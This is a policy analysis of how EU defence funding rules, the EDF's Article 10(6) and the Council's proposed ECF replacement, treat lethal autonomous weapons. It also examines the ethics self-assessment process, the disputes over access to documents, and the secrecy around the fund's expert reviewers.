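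An autonomous weapon that targets crewed vehicles and that nobody can control after launch might be easier to fund than the munition. Its maker would describe the target as a tank and the deaths of the crew as a consequence. If "strikes against humans" means strikes aimed at people, the rule doesn't apply, even though the weapon has no abort button. Parliament's first version of the rule would have excluded the weapon from funding.

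An anti-drone gun is the easiest case, because its targets carry no people and the exception for defensive countermeasures would cover it anyway. The same turret and tracking software might be able to fire at people, but the rule would apply to a project to adapt them only if the EU funded the adaptation.

Swarm navigation software lets dozens of drones fly together and divide an area between them. It is eligible for funding when no weapon is attached, even if the likely customers fly armed drones. An evaluator could object if the proposal described an armed version that nobody could control, but applicants can leave that out. Article 10(6) does not prevent an army or company from later combining the software with warheads at its own expense.

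### A useful precedent or an inadequate safeguard

Turek calls the regulation the first legally binding international act, in this case an EU one, to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Her best argument is that Article 10(6) bars money for illegal weapons anyway, so by adding a separate rule on autonomous ones, the legislators implied that existing international law was not enough. That is awkward for EU governments that have called specific rules on weapons targeting people unnecessary or unworkable.

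The precedent has limits, some of which Turek acknowledges. It restricts only EU money, so governments can still develop the same weapons with their own. They may also accept a term in a funding programme that they would refuse in a treaty. Turek writes that the wording "should not be seen as an end point", and wants EDF officials to explain in international talks how they apply the test.

Stop Killer Robots seeks a much broader rule, a treaty banning autonomous weapons that either target people or cannot be meaningfully controlled by people. The EDF rule excludes a weapon only if it meets both conditions. Turek notes that the Red Cross and several states also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the proposed treaty, the loitering munition would be illegal in its automatic mode because it targets people, with or without an abort button. The vehicle-hunting weapon would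 be illegal because nobody controls it.

ENAAT and Centre Delàs consider the safeguards inadequate for a different reason, because they object to the research itself. Akkerman and colleagues, including Brunet of Centre Delàs, complain that the EU's military funds promote "disruptive technologies" that would radically change the conduct of war. They place AI and automation in a third stage of the arms race, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. A rule about finished weapons does little to address this objection, as the swarm software shows.

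But software similar to that used in autonomous weapons can also guide drones that search for mines or survivors, and a rule against funding every possible component of such weapons would exclude much of modern military electronics. ENAAT can accept that result, but campaigners who want to limit only particular weapons need a narrower rule.

The Commission cannot lawfully fund a weapon that meets the definition. Its guidance also makes applicants state which functions of a weapon would be autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. These rules are a real constraint on funding weapons designed to hunt people with no means of human intervention, but a weak one on funding weapons that offer some means of intervention, which are the more likely candidates.

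### The proposed replacement

The ECF regulation would repeal the EDF law, including Article 10(6). The member states set out their replacement in June 2026 in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026), the partial negotiating position ("partial general approach") that left the fund's budget open.

That text no longer uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 51(19a) excludes lethal autonomous systems if they operate "outside a responsible chain of human command and control". It also excludes any that "cannot be used in compliance" with international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm.

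The reference to a chain of command echoes a principle that governments accepted in UN talks in 2019. A chain of command is a feature of an army, so a weapon arguably operates within one if an officer who answers to superiors orders the launch, even if nobody chooses the individual targets or can call off the attack. A stricter lawyer could reply that "control" must add something to "command", and that nobody controls a weapon they cannot stop. But this argument is harder to make than under the EDF law, because the text no longer ties control to the selection of targets.

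The humanitarian law test is also easy to pass, because a weapon fails it only if it has no lawful use. A system that could not tell soldiers from civilians might still be lawful to use against warships on the open sea.

| Example | EDF law, Article 10(6) | Council's ECF text, Article 51(19a) |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with automatic mode and abort button | Probably eligible, but open to challenge over whether control is "meaningful" | Eligible if a responsible commander orders its use and it has lawful uses |
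| Autonomous weapon aimed at crewed vehicles | Outside the rule if "strikes against humans" means strikes aimed at people | Within the rule, but eligible on the same conditions as the munition |
| Anti-drone gun | Eligible | Eligible |
| Swarm navigation software with no weapon | Eligible | Eligible, unless the project has a link to an excluded weapon |

The new rule is broader in some respects. It covers actions "related to" the excluded systems, not just their development, which matters because the ECF would also fund production and joint purchases. It has no exception for defensive countermeasures and is not limited to strikes against humans, so it also covers the vehicle-hunting weapon. A separate clause bars funding for cluster munitions, which not every member state has renounced.

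The wider scope achieves little if almost any weapon an army would buy can pass the tests. The Council's text would weaken the rule most for loitering munitions. Under the EDF law, an evaluator can reject such a project if the operator lacks real control over who the weapon attacks. To reject it under the Council's text, the evaluator would have to argue that the whole system lies outside a responsible chain of command or has no lawful use.

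The humanitarian law test also largely repeats the ban on funding illegal weapons, which the Council has kept in the same paragraph. This overlap would greatly weaken Turek's argument that the legislators considered existing law insufficient.

One argument for the Council's wording is that it would give companies a clearer idea of what they could propose. Military lawyers already review new weapons for compliance with humanitarian law, while governments have never agreed on what meaningful human control requires. But much of the added clarity would come from the rule excluding fewer weapons.

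Developers of swarm software might be able to avoid the rule. Under the Council's text, dual-use technology could receive support from any part of the ECF, but Article 51 is in the section on the defence industry. A company could present its software as a robotics project and apply to another part of the fund.

### The state of the negotiations

It is less clear what the Commission wanted in its 2025 proposal. The Council of the European Union kept the Commission's numbering, so the "a" in 19a suggests that the member states added the paragraph to this article or moved it there from elsewhere in the text. The version of the proposal that the Council published would also allow urgent awards based on applicants' own declarations of eligibility, with full checks up to three months after signature. That would make any exclusion easier to get around at first, although no advance payment could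 go out before the checks were complete.

The European Parliament wrote the original exclusion, but when its rapporteurs, the MEPs who draft its position, proposed six amendments to Article 51 in April 2026, none concerned autonomous weapons. The amendments dealt with foreign ownership, access to sensitive information, components and the make-up of consortia. The rapporteurs also proposed a programme for high-risk early defence research, whose managers would have "complete autonomy" in choosing some of the research areas. Their description of its board mentions scientists, engineers and industry representatives, but no ethicists or specialists in humanitarian law. A clear exclusion would be especially useful in such a programme.

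The industry committee adopted its position in November by 61 votes to 13, with 12 abstentions, and voted to open talks with the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). The position includes a defence research programme, and the negotiating mandate was due to go before the full Parliament at its 23 to 26 November session. The ECF is not yet law, so negotiators could still restore the meaningful-control test or combine it with the Council's broader scope.

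Campaigners have put more visible effort into the ECF's budget than into this clause, for example in their June 2026 letter to heads of government. ENAAT's *EU Defence Agency annual meeting* page now has notices for a July newsletter about funding and deregulation and a 1 December workshop, organised with Centre Delàs, on the arms industry's failure to provide human security.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether these would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Groups that want a treaty therefore still have no commitment to one.

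## Ethics checks and the fight for documents

The rule on autonomous weapons is effective only if funding applications are checked properly. In the European Defence Fund (EDF), applicants assess the ethical and legal problems of their own projects, and the Commission reviews these self-assessments with help from experts whose names it keeps secret. Peace groups call the self-assessments a box-ticking exercise. They have shown that the public can see very little of the process, but the secrecy also makes it hard for anyone to show whether the checks work.

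### From self-assessment to grant

Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) requires projects to comply with EU, national and international law, and with the ethical principles those laws reflect. The Commission has to check proposals before it signs a grant agreement:

1. The consortium fills in an ethics self-assessment.
2. The Commission and independent experts screen the proposal on the basis of that form, looking for "serious ethical issues".
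3. If they find any, the proposal gets a fuller ethics assessment "where appropriate".
4. The Commission writes conditions for ethically sensitive work into the grant agreement.
5. It must reject any proposal that it considers ethically unacceptable.

Before they start the relevant work, participants must also get any approvals that ethics committees or data protection authorities require, but the Commission sees these only if it asks for them.

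Besides the EDF's own questions about autonomy and human control, applicants have the EU's general guide for grants, *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), which covers topics from embryonic stem cells to the misuse of results. Brunet quotes its advice that AI developers must be able to explain how and why a system produces particular outcomes, and that people must be able to oversee the system. The guide lists three forms of oversight without choosing between them. A person can approve each decision ("human-in-the-loop"), watch the system and step in ("human-on-the-loop"), or decide when and how to use it ("human-in-command"). These standards are very different for a weapon, because an officer who launches a drone that then finds and kills people by itself is arguably "in command" of it.

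Article 7 obliges the Commission to make the ethics procedures "as transparent as possible". Campaigners can appeal to that wording, but it sets no minimum level of transparency, and Article 26 of the same law keeps the list of experts secret.

### ENAAT's request

On 28 May 2024 ENAAT asked the Commission's defence department for all documents on the legal and ethical compliance review of the 101 projects from the 2021 and 2022 calls, and on the procedures for that review. The correspondence is public under the title *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*.

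The department answered on 24 June. It interpreted the request as covering four documents: the guide for applicants, which was already public, two guidance notes on international humanitarian law (from November 2021 and November 2023), and a paper on the fund's methodology. It refused to release the notes and the paper.

Its legal ground was Article 4(3) of Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. The article protects opinions that officials write for internal use during deliberations. Even after an institution has taken its decision, it must withhold them if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless an "overriding public interest" justifies release.

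ENAAT appealed the next day, arguing that the public had an overriding interest in knowing that the EU was developing weapons lawfully. It added that Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, had promised MEPs the greatest possible transparency and had so far delivered nothing "other than self-congratulation". On 1 August the Commission's Secretariat-General, which decides such appeals, ordered the department to release all three papers. According to Brunet, the Secretariat-General agreed with ENAAT's arguments.

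Brunet describes the papers as basically a list of treaties and references, without the minimum requirements for a proper ethical assessment. If that is accurate, the original refusal looks worse, because it is hard to see how a list of public treaties could seriously undermine any decision.

That description of the methodology paper may be unfair. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission cited an internal "EDF Evaluation Methodology", which is probably the same document. It requires at least three experts for each proposal, no two from the same country and none from the project coordinator's country. But these rules cover who judges a project, not what the judges should count as unacceptable, which is what ENAAT wanted to know.

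ENAAT had also asked for the ethics reviews of 101 projects but received none. Its appeal covered only the three withheld papers and did not contest the department's narrow reading of the request. The exchange therefore did not settle whether the Commission would have to release a project's ethics review, perhaps with the technical details blacked out.

In *Request for EDF related documents*, the journalist Laure Brillaud asked for the self-assessments and expert assessments of the 60 projects from the 2021 call, along with the experts' names. AskTheEU, the website that hosts this request and the previous one, lists the Commission's answer as overdue.

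### Six projects in Parliament

Brunet's study for Centre Delàs and ENAAT, published in December 2024, also drew on parliamentary questions. In December 2023, Marc Botenga and Özlem Demirel, two MEPs from the Left group, asked the Commission about six projects from the 2021 call. Breton answered on 5 April 2024.

The study's summary claims that the six projects received "nearly half" of the call's funding, but the figures in the body give 34% (€396.7 million of €1,166 million). Brunet chose projects that each received more than €40 million and that he considered technologically representative. The average grant in the call was under €20 million, so they are better described as a sample of large projects. None came from the call's category for disruptive technologies, which campaigners worry about most.

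| Project | EU funding | What the MEPs asked | What the Commission answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOUS2, armoured vehicles | €94.8 million | How the vehicles will use AI, and whether any new ones will be unmanned | It will consider AI for vehicle control and threat assessment; no new unmanned vehicles |
| EPIIC, fighter cockpits | €75 million | Which tasks will be automatic and which the pilot will control | Pilots "always supervise" the aircraft they are responsible for; the grant agreement includes ethics conditions |
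| EICACS, joint operations by crewed aircraft and drones | €74.8 million | Five technical requirements for on-board AI, and the rules for certifying it | The project will write guidance on testing AI and apply an EU checklist for trustworthy AI |
| EPC, a patrol ship | €60 million | What weapons-related systems and AI the ship will carry, and what each company receives | It will study crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and AI for ship control and threat assessment; another body will publish the payments |
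| COUNTERACT, medical protection | €49.1 million | How it will prepare for chemical, biological and radiological threats | Four families of treatments, with a target stage of testing for each |
| EuroHAPS, high-altitude surveillance | €43 million | Whether AI will classify targets, and how often it will be wrong | No planned work on AI or machine learning |

Brunet finds the answers "indefinite and insufficient" and concludes that the Commission has an interest in hiding what the projects are really for. That is too sweeping, because the answers on COUNTERACT and EuroHAPS are fairly clear, and so is the denial that FAMOUS2 will build unmanned vehicles. The patrol ship grant pays for studies and an initial design, so perhaps nobody has decided yet what the ship will carry.

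The Commission's answer on EPIIC is harder to excuse. The MEPs had asked which tasks the pilot would control directly, and the Commission replied that pilots would supervise. That could mean choosing each of a drone's targets, or only watching a screen and being able to call off an attack. Meaningful human control depends on that difference. The Commission had already put the project through an ethics assessment when it replied.

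EPIIC is also the study's best evidence that the procedure has an effect. The Commission told the MEPs that the assessment had led to recommendations and conditions in the grant agreement, which it did not specify, and that it was monitoring whether the consortium followed them.

In June 2023, Demirel had asked more generally whether the Commission had ever modified, suspended or rejected a project on ethical grounds, and how often. The Commission took almost ten months to reply that it had rejected none of the proposals with a "conditional ethics clearance", because the applicants had done what the reviewers asked.

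This leaves out the most important cases, the proposals that failed to get even conditional clearance. The Commission also did not say how many proposals it had screened, sent for a full assessment or approved with conditions. Of the 142 proposals in the 2021 call, 82 received no money, and outsiders cannot tell whether ethics was a factor.

### Is it box-ticking?

Akkerman and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the pilot programmes in 2022, arguing that the EU had shifted states' duties under international humanitarian law onto the companies applying for money. This overstates the legal position, because Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (the source of the campaign group's name) requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, and a form completed by a company cannot replace that review. But a government may carry out its review years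 after the EU has paid for the design. When Demirel asked what steps the Commission took to ensure compliance with Article 36, the Commission replied that it ensured compliance but described no steps.

Self-assessment is common in EU funding, which makes sense because applicants know their technology best, but they also have the most to gain from describing it favourably. The maker of a loitering munition with an abort button, for example, will naturally present the button as meaningful control. ENAAT asks how an outside expert could reach a different view while relying on what the applicant declares.

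The Commission says experts get access to the proposal itself once they have signed their contracts, which partly answers this concern. The applicants wrote the proposal too, but partly to impress the people scoring the technology, and the fund's award criteria favour novelty. A consortium that boasts of autonomous targeting in one part of its application will find it awkward to play it down in another. It is not known whether the ethics experts compare the two parts.

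The "box-ticking" criticism is therefore a fair warning about the first step, but it has not been shown to apply to the whole procedure. Reviewers sometimes ask for more, as they did with EPIIC. EICACS is less reassuring, because the "Assessment List for Trustworthy AI" it applies is a self-assessment tool.

Brunet also argues that compliance with the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI is not enough, because current systems are not fully reliable, reproducible or explainable. But the guidelines already include those qualities. If Brunet is right about the technology, these systems cannot comply with the guidelines, and the Commission should explain why it accepted that they do.

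Campaigners sometimes treat missing information as proof of failure. ENAAT's short summary of the study, *Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects*, lists a "lack of control" over unmanned systems that use AI among the problems identified. The study itself describes the available information as vague and calls for details of what the systems could do on their own. It identifies no funded weapon that breaks the EDF's rules and no serious problem that reviewers missed.

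The Commission also did not use the Financial Regulation, the EU's general law on spending, to exclude any company from the 2021 call, although some recipients had faced corruption allegations or cases. This counts against the Commission and may justify closer scrutiny of the companies, but it is not evidence about the ethics checks on their projects.

The lack of known rejections is also ambiguous. Reviewers may be lenient, or companies may rarely propose plainly illegal weapons and may fix lesser problems when someone points them out. It would help to know what the conditions required, because an order to redesign a targeting system is a real check, while a request for another report may not be. The Commission could publish a yearly count of proposals assessed, rejected and approved with conditions, and the types of condition imposed, without naming experts or revealing technical details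 of weapons. Its failure to do so is hard to reconcile with "as transparent as possible".

The European Commission reports in its interim evaluation of the fund that Ukrainian forces are using autonomous surveillance and threat-recognition software from AI4DEF, a project in the second pilot programme. The Commission counts this as a success, and it may well be one. It also means that technology from these programmes can reach a battlefield while the public still knows very little about how the Commission reviews such projects.

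### The secret experts

The Commission normally publishes the names of the outside experts who evaluate proposals for EU money, but the EDF law makes an exception. The Commission told the Ombudsman that secrecy protects the experts from pressure, and that publishing their names would reveal their expertise in a sensitive field and undermine their security credentials. It also said that because some topics attract only a few proposals, an outsider might work out who had judged which one. National officials on the fund's programme committee see the list every year.

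These are decent reasons for hiding the names of specialists in fields such as underwater warfare, but weaker ones for hiding the names of ethics experts, because it is harder to infer from their field which proposal they read. The Commission could at least publish the ethics experts' professional backgrounds in aggregate. Article 7 calls for a variety of backgrounds, including recognised expertise in defence ethics, but Article 26 directs the recruitment calls to defence ministries, other government bodies, research institutes, universities, business associations and arms companies. An academic specialist in humanitarian law could apply, but humanitarian and human rights organisations are not on the list.

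Finabel (2024), which works on cooperation between European armies, shares the peace groups' complaint. It calls the fund opaque and difficult to review from outside, and warns that "less-than-independent independent experts" might influence the fund's priorities.

Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, took up the question of the experts' independence in December 2022 (*Ombudsman asks for more information on ethics rules*, 2022). According to a later Ombudsman note, she pointed out that there was no public information on how the Commission applied its conflict-of-interest rules or balanced its panels. She opened a formal inquiry in November 2023.

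The Commission told her that about 300 people had offered to serve as experts and that 52 of them had declared an actual or possible conflict of interest. For the 2021 calls, it found that two ethics experts had conflicts and moved them to another call. It had never audited an expert.

O'Reilly closed the inquiry in December 2024. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts*, she found that the Commission relied largely on what the experts said about themselves and did not systematically check their investments or family ties. Her staff read nine internal notes on declared conflicts, and seven lacked a full record of the assessment, but in all nine cases the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposal concerned. She suggested a detailed declaration of interests and a standard template for assessing conflicts, but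 saw no need for further inquiries.

ENAAT had told the Commission that the Ombudsman shared its concerns about secrecy around the ethics checks and excessive reliance on applicants' self-assessments. The 2024 decision only partly supports this claim. O'Reilly criticised the reliance on experts to declare their own interests, but not the reliance on companies to assess their own weapons. She did not examine whether the ethics reviews reached the right conclusions.

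The Commission has since agreed to ask experts about family connections with the defence industry and direct shareholdings in defence companies, though not about the sums invested. Its *Information from the Commission regarding the suggestions for improvement* also describes plans for software to compare these declarations with the companies in each proposal, and later to search public sources for undeclared links. This would address much of O'Reilly's criticism, but it would not give the public access to any more information.

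### The interim evaluation and the successor fund

The interim evaluation gave the Commission a chance to answer its critics, because Article 29 of the EDF law required it to assess the rules on experts and how the ethics procedures were working. Yet the report the Commission sent to Parliament and the Council in June 2025 has no passage on ethics checks. Readers have to look for the required assessment in the accompanying staff working document, the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025).

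The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2025), which checks the quality of the Commission's evaluations, had sent the draft back in May, partly because the draft's conclusions did not reflect the analysis "in a balanced way". The final report praises the fund as a "must have" programme and devotes a section to simplifying it for applicants.

The Council of the European Union would keep the list of expert evaluators secret under its June 2026 negotiating position on the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF), the EDF's proposed successor. It also wants defence research to have its own rules within the ECF, so campaigners cannot count on Horizon Europe's more open practices carrying over. The duties to be "as transparent as possible" and to evaluate the ethics procedures will lapse with the EDF law unless the final ECF text restates them. Negotiators could also add a duty to publish yearly figures on the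 ethics checks, which could be done without naming any experts.
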